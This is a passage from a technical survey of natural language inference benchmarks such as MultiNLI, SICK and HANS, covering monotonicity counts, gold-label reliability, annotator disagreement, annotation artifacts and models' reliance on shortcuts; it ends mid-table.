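Researchers have counted operators and monotonicity inferences in MultiNLI in several ways, with results that seem hard to reconcile.

| What was counted | Where | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses with a downward or non-monotone operator | matched development set | 3,329 of 10,000 | 33% |
| Pairs with negation in both sentences | whole corpus | about 18,000 | about 4% |
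| Pairs with "no" or "never" in both sentences | training set | 1,700 | 0.4% |
| Downward inferences | training set | 77 | 0.02% |

The first count comes from *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (Choi, 2026), a study of disagreement between annotators. The share was similar in the mismatched set (3,402 of 9,946) but much lower in SNLI (551 of 9,986). An earlier paper, *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026), lists the words that the counting program looks for, including negation, "few", "without", "every", "most", "many", "only", superlatives and ordinals.

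The program sometimes counts words that aren't operators. It marks "It was 37 degrees last night" as non-monotone because of "last", and "A little girl is blowing the petals" as downward because of "little". It also misses some operators, such as "impossible". Choi labelled 200 hypotheses by hand, half of them from pairs on which annotators had disagreed, and the program was right about whether a hypothesis contained an operator for 90.5% of them. "About a third" is therefore a fair estimate of how many hypotheses contain an operator, but it doesn't measure how many labels depend on one.

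An operator in the hypothesis affects the label through monotonicity only if the premise contains a matching operator and the two sentences differ inside its scope. In one MultiNLI pair, the premise is that children who tend their gardens have a new appreciation of the land, and the hypothesis is "All of the children love working in their gardens." "All" makes "children" a downward position, but the premise has no matching "all". The label is neutral because the premise does not imply that the children love the work, and it would still be neutral if "all" became "some".

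The second count covers pairs with negation in both sentences. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, found about 18,000 such pairs in MultiNLI and only 38 in SNLI. They warned that even these might not involve the kind of monotonicity reasoning they wanted to study. Yanaka and colleagues counted only pairs with "no" or "never" in both sentences, which partly explains why their total of 1,700 is so much lower. They found that most of these pairs were not downward inferences either.

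Two MultiNLI pairs show the difference. In the first, the premise ends by saying that a broadcaster "still insists it's not commercial", and the hypothesis repeats that it "insists it is not commercial". Both sentences contain "not", but the label would still be entailment if it were removed from both. In the second, which is one of the 77 downward inferences, the premise is "No racin' on the Range" and the hypothesis is "No horse racing is allowed on the Range." Because of "no", replacing "racing" with the more specific "horse racing" preserves entailment. Removing "no" from both sentences would change the label to neutral, because racing on the Range need not involve horses.

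Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, applied a similar test by hand to 100 MultiNLI pairs containing negation. They found that dropping the negation would not change the label in 52% of the pairs. They also found that 22.63% of MultiNLI's sentences contain negation, which is within the range for ordinary English, compared with 1.19% in SNLI.

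Negation made no difference in 78% of the entailments and 83% of the neutral pairs, but in only 24% of the contradictions. When negation matters in MultiNLI, it therefore usually creates a contradiction, as it does in SICK. In one pair, which tests exclusion, a telephone speaker says that someone noticed something, and the hypothesis is that no one noticed. The choice between entailment and neutral, where the direction of monotonicity matters, seldom depends on negation.

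Yanaka and colleagues suggest that downward inferences are rare because some of them feel unnatural without a suitable context. The writing task is probably at least as important a reason. A worker asked to write a sentence that is definitely true given the premise can say less than the premise does, and has little reason to keep a "no" and make the noun after it more specific. When Yanaka and colleagues marked a phrase in a downward position and asked workers to make it more specific, the workers wrote 8,160 hypotheses. Not all of these were natural or clear, but people can write such pairs when asked to.

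The 77 downward inferences make up about 0.02% of the 392,702 training pairs, or about one in 5,100. If the test set has the same proportion, a model that got every downward inference wrong would lose about 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. Papers usually report accuracy to one decimal place, so rounding would normally hide the loss.

Yanaka and colleagues do not explain how they identified the 77 pairs, and a looser definition would probably find more. But even if the true number were ten times higher, the loss would be only 0.2 points. Upward inferences are certainly more common, as the Boston example suggests, although these counts do not include them. A model can therefore score high on MultiNLI while always treating a more general hypothesis as entailed, whatever the operator.

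### Scores since 2018

The best MultiNLI scores rose by about 20 points between the corpus's first release and 2019, and have changed little since. In the table below, the ESIM score is from Williams and colleagues, the BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and DeBERTa scores are from *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026), and the last three are from *NeoBERT* (2025). Some scores are for the development set, so small differences mean little.

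| Model | Year | MultiNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 2017 | 72.3% |
| BERT (large) | 2018 | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 90.2% |
| T5 | 2019 | 92.2% |
| DeBERTa (large) | 2020 | 91.1% |
| DeBERTaV3 (large) | 2021 | 91.9% |
| ModernBERT (large) | 2024 | 90.8% |
| NeoBERT | 2025 | 89.0% |

The jump in 2018 came from pretraining on large amounts of text. T5, which writes the label as a word instead of choosing it with a classifier, still has the highest score in the table. Newer encoders such as NeoBERT are meant to get similar results at a smaller size, not to beat T5. NeoBERT has at least 100 million fewer parameters than the large models it is compared with. Disagreement between people limits how much higher scores can usefully go. Most models in the table already match the gold labels more often than individual annotators did (88.7%), even though the annotators' votes helped decide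 those labels.

Researchers still use MultiNLI as part of GLUE, a set of language tasks for comparing models. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), the paper that introduced ModernBERT, notes that many regard GLUE as saturated but that it is still among the most common tests for smaller encoders. For example, *ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports a MultiNLI score of 83.4% for an encoder with only 32 million parameters, about three points below the large BERT of 2018. It also trains the model on MultiNLI before training it further on three smaller GLUE tasks that also compare pairs of sentences.

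LLM developers now rarely report MultiNLI scores, so Dikaios and colleagues tested five small open models themselves, prompting them with zero to 15 worked examples. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, scored highest at 80.9%, followed by Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini at 80.7%. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored lowest at 50.4%.

These scores are well below those of fine-tuned encoders, but the encoders were trained on about 393,000 labelled examples, while the prompts gave no definition of entailment. The results also depended on the examples in the prompt. With five or fewer examples, Phi-4-mini gave nearly every pair the same label. As with SICK, results from small models are weak evidence of how the strongest LLMs would perform.

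### NLI classifiers as automatic judges

Researchers can also use classifiers trained on MultiNLI to check text that other programs generate. They give the classifier a trusted text as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. They treat a high probability of entailment as evidence that the trusted text supports the generated text, and a high probability of contradiction as evidence of an error. Dikaios and colleagues mention detecting hallucinations, statements that a model has made up, as one such use. MultiNLI suits this work because it is large and covers many kinds of text. Cui and colleagues also used it for other languages, training multilingual encoders on its English pairs and testing them on translations into five languages.

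In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) used a multilingual NLI classifier as one of several automatic judges. They gave 12 LLMs four-character Chinese, Japanese and Korean expressions with the characters scrambled, and asked for the correct order and a one-line explanation of the meaning. The classifier estimated the probability that the explanation entailed a reference definition, and the probability of the reverse. The score was the higher of the two for the best-matching definition. When the team replaced parts of their scoring method, including the NLI classifier, the ranking of the LLMs stayed much the same.

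Taking the higher probability lets an explanation score well even if it is too general or too specific. It also hides mistakes about direction, since a classifier that confuses the two directions can still produce the same maximum. These mistakes can change the result when a summary is checked against its source, because only one direction counts. For example, a program might summarise a notice that says "No dogs are allowed" as "No animals are allowed". A classifier that has learned only that "dog" can be replaced with "animal" will accept the summary, although the notice does not ban cats.

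## How far can the gold labels be trusted?

SICK and MultiNLI both take their gold labels from majority votes, which are reliable only if the annotators understand the question in the same way. SICK's annotators did not know whether the two sentences were about the same people. MultiNLI's instructions removed most of that doubt, but annotators still had to decide how certain a conclusion must be to count as entailed.

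### Does "a woman" mean the same woman?

SICK's workers saw one example of each label but no definitions, and they weren't told that the sentences came from captions. *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (Kalouli, Buis and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the problem, the pair "A woman is carrying a bag" and "A woman is not carrying a bag", which SICK labels neutral. Both sentences can be true if they describe different women, but not if they describe the same woman at the same moment.

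People usually introduce what a picture shows with "a", so the choice of whether both sentences describe the same person or thing affects many pairs. *Correcting Contradictions*, by Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, reports that workers tended to label such pairs neutral. But the labels are inconsistent. "A man is laughing" and "A man is crying" are labeled a contradiction, although there could be two men. Another pair, in which a man, a woman and two girls are walking on a beach in one sentence and sitting on it in the other, is labeled neutral.

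Workers' answers sometimes changed with the order of the sentences. This should not happen with contradiction, because if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. In *Textual Inference*, Kalouli, Real and de Paiva counted 611 pairs (6% of SICK) in which workers had found a contradiction in one direction only. In 603 of them, the other direction was neutral. For example, workers decided that "An Asian woman in a crowd is not carrying a black bag" contradicts the same sentence without "not", but that the reverse is neutral. Different workers judged each order, so the labels can differ when the two groups make different assumptions about who the woman is. The researchers examined 108 of the 611 pairs and traced 81 to this cause. SICK labels a pair as a contradiction only if a majority chose contradiction in both orders, so all 603 pairs were labelled neutral.

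In the other eight pairs, workers said that the first sentence entails the second and that the second contradicts the first. In one pair, a lady cracks an egg into a bowl in the first sentence and into a dish in the second. A bowl is a kind of dish, so the first sentence entails the second, but the reverse direction should be labeled neutral. Workers seem to have treated the two words there as alternatives, like "cat" and "dog".

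### Correcting SICK by hand

*Correcting Contradictions* repairs the one-way contradictions by assuming that both sentences in a pair describe the same people and the same event, provided that each sentence makes a single statement and the two are close in meaning. Under this rule, a sentence about a man getting off a car contradicts one about a man getting into a car. Without the rule, each "a" could refer to a different person or thing, and nearly all of these pairs would be neutral. The paper notes that annotators may disagree about what counts as close.

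One of their examples pairs "A man is eating a banana" with "The man is not eating a banana by a tree". They label it neutral because the tree makes it hard to assume that both sentences are about the same man. Monotonicity gives the same label more simply. "Not" creates a downward context, so "The man is not eating a banana by a tree" is weaker than "The man is not eating a banana". Even if there is only one man, both sentences in the pair are true if he is eating a banana indoors.

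The team also checked all 1,513 pairs in which the first sentence entails the second but the second is neutral towards the first. They judged 178 of these labels (12%) wrong, and classed 148 of those as errors with no obvious cause. A few of the others involve modifiers that cancel the noun. Workers had accepted that "A cartoon airplane is landing" entails "A plane is landing", but a cartoon airplane is not a plane. A program that always allows modifiers to be dropped in upward contexts will make the same mistake, and its answer will be marked correct.

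In later work, the team checked pairs that differ by one word against WordNet, a database of word relations. According to Hu and colleagues, the two checks together covered 3,016 pairs and changed 409 labels, more than one in eight. These pairs are not a random sample, so the rate may not hold for the rest of SICK. The test set contains 196 of the changed labels, so a program that always gave the corrected answer could score at most 96% on the original test labels.

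Experts also disagreed about the corrections. When two members of Hu's team relabelled the 409 pairs, they agreed with the first team on only 246 and settled the others by discussion. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with authors from both teams, says that roughly 100 of the corrections had problems.

That paper extends the check to the whole corpus. The team ran five logic-based programs on all 9,927 pairs in the larger version of SICK. They automatically accepted an entailment or contradiction label if at least three programs agreed with the original label, and a neutral label only if all five did. Three members of the team then independently labelled each of the 3,138 remaining pairs. The work took two years. They gave each pair a strict label, as a judge or logician would, and a common-sense label where that differed. The table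 compares the original labels with the corrected ones, using the strict labels for the full corpus.

| Change of label | First corrections (3,016 pairs) | Full re-annotation (9,927 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| neutral → contradiction | 190 | 699 |
| entailment → neutral | 198 | 241 |
| neutral → entailment | 14 | 49 |
| entailment → contradiction | 7 | 36 |
| contradiction → neutral or entailment | 0 | 39 |
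| Total | 409 | 1,064 |

The team also marked 112 pairs as ungrammatical or absurd. In all, about 12% of SICK's pairs lost their original label. Two thirds of the changed labels went from neutral to contradiction, and many of these changes follow from the new assumption that both sentences describe the same event. The original workers didn't know about that assumption, so it is a little unfair to call their labels errors.

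For monotonicity, the important changes are the 290 between entailment and neutral, about 3% of the corpus. This is probably an underestimate, because the automatic step would miss an entailment that the original workers and all five programs had overlooked. Even so, SICK's labels are much more reliable on the direction of an inference than on contradiction.

The corrections change models' scores. RoBERTa, trained on the original labels, matched 90.5% of the original test labels but only 83.9% of the strict ones. After training on strict labels, it matched 87.9% of the strict test labels. On the 575 test pairs where the strict and original labels differ, it matched 19.5% of the strict labels after training on the original labels and 57.2% after training on the strict ones. A model that had learned the original labels perfectly would score zero on these pairs, so the 19.5% is little evidence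 that they are inherently difficult, although Kalouli and colleagues interpret such low figures that way.

### Do clearer instructions help?

The 2019 experiment tested whether better guidelines could prevent the problem. Twelve graduate students labelled 224 SICK pairs in both directions, with three students judging each direction. The students were to imagine the first sentence as a caption, assume that both sentences described the same people and event, and ignore the difference between "a" and "the". They also explained each answer. Their labels differed from SICK's in 17% of cases.

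The students agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and they still confused neutral with contradiction. In one pair, the first sentence describes two sumo wrestlers fighting and the second describes a man riding a water toy. The label should be neutral, since the first sentence gives no information about the man, but a student chose contradiction because "the subjects and activities are completely different". Another student chose neutral over contradiction for a different pair, suggesting that a girl could be getting a tattoo and having one removed at the same time. Kalouli, Real and colleagues, who also used pairs from SNLI, likewise found that good guidelines make the task easier only up to a point.

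Some students also misjudged the direction of entailment. All 12 agreed that a dog sprinting in the water entails a dog running in the water. When the sentences were swapped, 25% still chose entailment and 75% chose neutral. Some explained that running and sprinting are more or less the same in everyday situations. This is only one pair, but it suggests that a vote is less reliable when the hypothesis replaces a general word with a more specific one in an upward context than when it does the reverse.

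Yanaka and Mineshima (2022), in *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity*, built the same-event assumption into JSICK, a Japanese version of SICK. A translator who hadn't seen the labels translated SICK's 6,077 sentences, and native speakers labelled the pairs again. These annotators were told that both sentences in a pair describe the same situation or event. They had to pass ten test questions first, and the researchers checked every majority label.

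All three annotators agreed on 70.1% of pairs, and at least two agreed on nearly all the rest. Contradictions rose only slightly, from 14.7% of pairs in SICK to 16.3% in JSICK, whereas the strict English re-annotation raised them to about 22%. The comparison is rough because translation also changed some meanings. Japanese has no articles and often does not mark plurals, and such grammatical differences changed 242 labels to neutral. Still, one sentence in the instructions evidently had less effect than a team of experts applying detailed rules.

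### Disagreement in MultiNLI

In MultiNLI, where reference is less of a problem, much of the disagreement is about how much a reader may infer beyond the text. For example, one item pairs the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" with the hypothesis that some of these offices are very unhelpful. Of 100 people, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Neutral is correct on a strict reading, but "can be" suggests that some offices are not helpful, which favors entailment, while a casual reader may take the premise as general praise, which favors contradiction.

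Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether such splits are merely noise. As Kalouli and colleagues describe, the study replaced the three labels with a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true", which corresponded to a scale from −50 to 50 that raters could not see. The disagreement persisted as more people answered, although more answers should have revealed a single underlying value if carelessness were the only cause. One average score could not represent this disagreement. An average of 25, for example, could mean that everyone was fairly confident the statement was true, or that half were certain and the other half thought the premise left the matter open.

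ChaosNLI (2020), by Nie, Zhou and Bansal, measured disagreement on a larger scale by collecting 100 labels per pair. It has 1,514 pairs from SNLI, 1,599 from MultiNLI's matched development set, and others from a dataset for a different task. For each of the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, exactly three of the original five workers had chosen the gold label. At least 16% of the matched development pairs therefore have gold labels chosen by a bare majority.

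Kalouli and colleagues report that the majority label changed for about 30% of the SNLI examples in ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per example instead of five. The rate for SNLI as a whole must be lower, since ChaosNLI left out the pairs on which four or five of the original workers had agreed. But for pairs decided by a single vote, the gold label is weak evidence of which label most people would choose.

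When annotators disagree, those in the minority may have made a mistake or had a good reason for their label. VariErr (2024), by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, separates the two. As *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it, four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, giving each pair one or more labels and explaining each label. In a second round, they judged whether the 1,933 explanations were valid, which produced 7,732 judgements. A label could then be classed as an error if even the annotator who had written its explanation did not judge that explanation valid.

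Choi reports figures for 498 of these pairs, of which 333 received more than one label in the first round. In the second round, the annotators judged at least one label to be an error in 117 of those 333 pairs (35%) and accepted every label in the other 216. About two thirds of the disagreements were legitimate by the annotators' own standards, although these pairs come from a collection chosen for close votes.

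Annotators' individual habits also affect the labels. Three of the four annotators chose neutral more than half the time, one of them in nearly 60% of answers, while the fourth chose it in 44%. Hong and colleagues also found pairs of annotators who gave the same kind of reason for different labels. For example, both might point out that the premise does not mention something, but one would conclude neutral and the other contradiction. SICK's students did the same with the sumo wrestlers. The gold label from a panel of five can therefore depend on who is on it.

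### Do monotonicity operators cause disagreement?

Words such as "not", "every" and "most" might make labels less reliable, since annotators who lose track of an operator will reach a different answer from those who follow it. Choi tested this in two studies, using a program that searches the hypothesis for downward and non-monotone operators.

The first study used the 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. Choi measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all 100 people choose the same label and highest when the three labels are equally common. Pairs with an operator in the hypothesis had higher entropy, with a Cliff's delta of 0.284. This means that a random pair with an operator has more disagreement than a random pair without one about 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

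Part of the difference arises because MultiNLI has more operators and more disagreement than SNLI. Within MultiNLI alone, the difference between downward and upward hypotheses was only 0.110. Operator type explained less than 4% of the variation in entropy between pairs. Choi also found that mistakes by the program could account for most of the effect if they fell on the wrong pairs. In VariErr, annotators made about as many errors and gave about the same kinds of explanation whether or not operators were present.

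The second study used nearly 30,000 pairs from the full SNLI and MultiNLI development sets and measured how many of the original five workers agreed. Choi predicted less agreement on hypotheses with operators and decided beforehand that a difference below 0.10 would be too small to matter. In all seven comparisons, agreement was instead slightly higher when an operator was present, by at most 0.059.

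Choi's preferred explanation is selection. ChaosNLI has only pairs with a three-vote majority, which can come from a pair that divides people or from a clear pair on which two workers slipped. This selection can reverse a comparison. Suppose that four fifths of the pairs with operators get 95% agreement and the rest split people evenly between two labels, while every pair without an operator gets 80% agreement. Average agreement is then higher with operators, at 86% against 80%. But clear pairs rarely produce such a narrow majority, so nearly nine in ten of the operator pairs selected are the evenly split ones, and operators appear to cause disagreement in the selected sample.

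The two studies measure disagreement on different scales, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. The second is the better guide to the benchmarks as a whole, and its results give no reason to distrust a label just because the hypothesis contains an operator. Neither study shows how well people handle downward inferences, because these are too rare to affect the averages much.

### One correct label or a distribution?

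Researchers have argued since the first textual entailment competitions about what the labels should record. In 2005, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch wanted the task to specify which kinds of inference and world knowledge were allowed. Manning replied in 2006 that untrained people should judge the pairs naturally, without detailed guidelines. The large datasets mostly followed Manning. Disagreements among their annotators later led Pavlick and Kwiatkowski to propose that models should predict the whole distribution of human answers instead of one label. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, argue that researchers still often mischaracterise the logical properties of the task, and that a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing which notion of inference the labels capture.

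A distribution of labels preserves information that a majority vote discards. In the tourist office example, a model that gives neutral a probability of 49% describes readers better than one that is certain of a single label. Kalouli and colleagues object that the percentages do not show why people differ. Given "A group of people is on a beach", a casual reader says it entails that the group is near the sea, while a strict reader says neutral because lakes also have beaches. A figure of 60% entailment combines these two standards and does not show that the answer is clear under each.

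They propose recording both answers and tried this with crowdworkers on 100 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. Ten people labelled each pair twice, once as a judge in court and once as a person on the street. The majority label was the same in both roles for 45 pairs. For 38 others, the majority chose neutral as judges and entailment as people on the street. In one of these 38, the premise says that most of *Slate* will not be published next week, and the hypothesis is that *Slate* won't be published much this summer. Of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators, 62 had labelled this pair entailment, 31 neutral and seven contradiction. The results suggest that non-experts can tell the two standards apart, though asking for two labels may itself encourage people to give different ones.

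Only 307 SICK pairs, about 3% of the corpus, needed two labels. For these simple captions, one label is usually enough once annotators know what to assume about reference. MultiNLI has more pairs whose label depends on the standard annotators apply, but nobody has relabelled the whole corpus this way.

A test of monotonicity needs the strict label. Running does not entail sprinting, however many people accept the inference. A distribution of labels is more useful for predicting what readers will conclude from a text. But strict rules do not remove all disagreement, because someone still has to decide what the words mean. Kalouli and colleagues' strict label for the inference from a girl eating a cupcake to "A woman is eating a cupcake" is entailment, but it would be neutral if "woman" meant an adult, as in Moss's flute example. On the pairs they labelled by hand, the team's agreement on strict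 labels was 0.635, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

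## Can a model score well without relating the two sentences?

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so it should be impossible to work out from the hypothesis alone. "A boy is asleep" could have any of the three labels, depending on the premise. Researchers test a dataset by training a classifier on its hypotheses and labels, without the premises. If this hypothesis-only model beats a program that always gives the most common label, the hypotheses contain annotation artifacts, which are patterns left by the way the dataset was written.

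### Cues in the hypothesis

Gururangan and colleagues ran this test with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that considers only which words and two-word sequences a text contains.

| Test set | Always the most common label | Hypothesis-only model |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

They trace the cues to habits that crowdworkers probably adopted to write hypotheses quickly. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock.

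- For entailment, the worker made the description vaguer: there are "at least three people" on the dock.
- For neutral, the worker added a purpose: she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family".
- For contradiction, the worker added a "not": she is not taking money for her sticks.

The same habits show up in word counts. In MultiNLI, vague words such as "some" and "something" are signs of entailment, "because" and "popular" of neutral, and "nothing" of contradiction. No single word is common ("because" appears in 4.1% of neutral hypotheses and "nothing" in 1.4% of contradictions), so the classifier has to combine many weak cues. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of a true caption was about "animals outdoors", and both words are among the strongest cues for entailment in that corpus.

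Some of these cues are by-products of upward monotonicity. A worker asked to write something true about a dog can write "animal", so "animal" in a hypothesis suggests entailment even without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues point out that each pair can still be correct, since "animal" is more general than "dog". The problem is how the pairs are distributed across labels. *Competency Problems* (2021) goes further and argues that every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious in any language understanding task. By that standard, "animal" should be equally common under all three labels. Pairs with downward contexts would help, because "No dog barked" neither entails nor contradicts "No animal barked", but MultiNLI has very few of them.

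To see whether full models depend on the cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had mislabelled. They tested three neural networks that read both sentences. On matched MultiNLI pairs, the best of them, DIIN, scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. ESIM scored 86.2% and 59.3%. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues.

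The drop is weaker evidence than it looks because the hard pairs are those on which the cues suggest the wrong label, and they probably include a disproportionate number of doubtful gold labels. fastText scores 0% on them by construction, so DIIN's 64.1% must come largely from something other than the cues fastText had learned.

### Why SICK passes this test

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) tested a neural network on ten datasets, given only the hypothesis from each pair. The network scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. On SICK it answered "neutral" every time, so its score of 56.87% was the share of neutral pairs in the test set.

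The likely reason is that SNLI's and MultiNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis with a label in mind, while SICK's workers only judged pairs that already existed. SNLI's workers, for example, often contradicted a scene of people doing something by writing that the people were sleeping. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of SNLI hypotheses with "sleeping" were contradictions. In SICK, the same sentence also appears in several pairs, often with different labels, so one sentence alone is a poor guide to a pair's label.

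SICK's result is limited because the network had fewer than 5,000 pairs to learn from, and a hypothesis-only model can't detect a shortcut that uses both sentences. The SemEval organisers had already found such shortcuts in SICK, where word overlap and negative words helped a lot in predicting the labels. Counting shared words uses the premise, but it doesn't require working out who did what to whom.

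### HANS and the word-overlap shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a challenge set, HANS, to detect shortcuts of this kind. It targets three rules of thumb that a model might learn from MultiNLI. The table gives an example where each rule wrongly predicts entailment, along with the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MultiNLI.

| Heuristic | What it treats as entailed | Example where it fails | BERT, when the heuristic is right | BERT, when it is wrong |
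|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | any unbroken string of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

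HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would score 50%. The same BERT model scored 84% on MultiNLI.

The team generated 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates, half supporting a heuristic and half contradicting it. They chose words that make every sentence plausible, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd. One template swaps subject and object, so that "The senators mentioned the artist" becomes "The artist mentioned the senators", the same change SICK's scrambling rule made to the turtle and the fish. BERT got none of this template's pairs right.

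Training on MultiNLI encourages a model to learn the heuristics. The training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn that a missing "not" means contradiction and still keep the heuristic. Many of the supporting pairs are also valid inferences. Dropping "happy" from "Happy professors mentioned the lawyer" is valid because the word is in an upward-monotone position.

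Some HANS sentences are difficult for people too. Crowdworkers scored 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. But difficulty alone would not explain BERT's errors, because nearly all of them were false entailments, while the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%).

### One score, a hundred different models

The 0% score on swapped subjects and objects was partly due to chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

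| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| of which subject-object swap | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, subsequence wrong | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent wrong | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On MultiNLI, any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of sentence pairs on average. Yet on the swapped sentences, some copies almost always ignored word order, while others took account of it more than half the time. A model can therefore score 84% on MultiNLI whether or not it usually takes account of word order in such sentences.

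This variation makes results from a single training run hard to compare. For example, *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) reports that on examples where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, the base version of BERT scored 55% and the large version 83%. The base version's score is at the top of the range for the 100 copies, so that run was probably lucky. The large version's score is well above that range, which suggests that its extra layers helped.

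The large version still scored only 31% where the subsequence heuristic is wrong and 45% where the constituent heuristic is wrong. It never classified "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author" as leaving open whether the actor helped anyone. *UNMASK* (2026) found the same weakness in the base version, reporting that BERT with standard training averaged 10%, 1% and 5% on the three kinds of failure over three runs.

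### Does a trained model use the cues?

A high hypothesis-only score proves that a dataset contains cues, but not that a model with access to both sentences uses them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a student who learns from examples that make cheating possible. If the teacher removes the relevant information, the student has to cheat, but a student who sees everything may still learn to do the task properly.

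To test this, they took 300 SNLI pairs that simple models had labelled correctly and rewrote each premise so that the label changed. The hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise set in a lush green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label becomes entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same label as before and get every rewritten pair wrong.

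RoBERTa chose the new label for about 73% of the pairs, compared with 91% accuracy on SNLI's ordinary test set, so it used the premise most of the time. But when the label changed from neutral to entailment, it was right for only 42% of the pairs. That figure is rough because it comes from just 50 pairs, but distinguishing entailment from neutral matters most for monotonicity.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and applied it to MultiNLI. They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from a random other pair. The two sentences are then unrelated, so the label should change to neutral. The researchers checked 50 of the new pairs by hand and found that the old label was wrong for all of them.

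When the premise was made irrelevant to the hypothesis, twelve models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time. Models trained on RTE, a smaller dataset with weaker cues, did so at least 97% of the time. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) found a similar reliance on the hypothesis in SNLI. When the premises were uninformative, RoBERTa was 23.3 points more accurate on easy hypotheses than on hard ones.

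Elazar and colleagues then added pairs with random premises, labelled neutral, to the training data of T5-large. The share of answers that changed with the premise rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 89.3%. MultiNLI accuracy therefore did not distinguish a model that often ignored the premise from one that almost never did.

GPT-3 was affected too, even without fine-tuning on MultiNLI. It changed its answer 93% of the time when the prompt had no worked examples but only 62% of the time when it had nine, even though the examples improved its accuracy. A model can pass this test by counting shared words, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. HANS tests whether models rely on that shortcut.

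### Removing the nouns

Researchers can also test what a score depends on by deleting words a person would need. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns, all the verbs, or all the words of another class from both sentences. In other versions they shuffled the words or left out the premise. Removing nouns should be especially damaging, since nobody can tell whether "dog" entails "animal" when both words are missing.

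Talman and others had found that fine-tuned encoders lose surprisingly little accuracy when words are removed from the sentence pairs, and the new study reproduced this. RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8% when nouns were removed from the test pairs. When nouns were removed from the training pairs instead, it still scored 85.8% on the intact test pairs.

To compare models with different starting scores, the study reports the share of above-chance performance that each one keeps:

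R = 100 × (score after removal − chance) / (original score − chance)

With three labels, chance accuracy is 33.3%. R is the percentage of a model's above-chance accuracy that remains, so it is 100 if accuracy doesn't drop and 0 if it drops to chance. RoBERTa's accuracy drops from 87.8% to 72.8%, so its R is (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72%.

The study tested eight LLMs without training them on the benchmarks. It compared MultiNLI with ANLI, a dataset that has fewer easy cues because its annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) had found that models given only the hypothesis scored at chance on ANLI, although it trained them on fairly small datasets. The ANLI figures in the table are averages over the dataset's three parts.

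| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | Kept without nouns | ANLI accuracy | Kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
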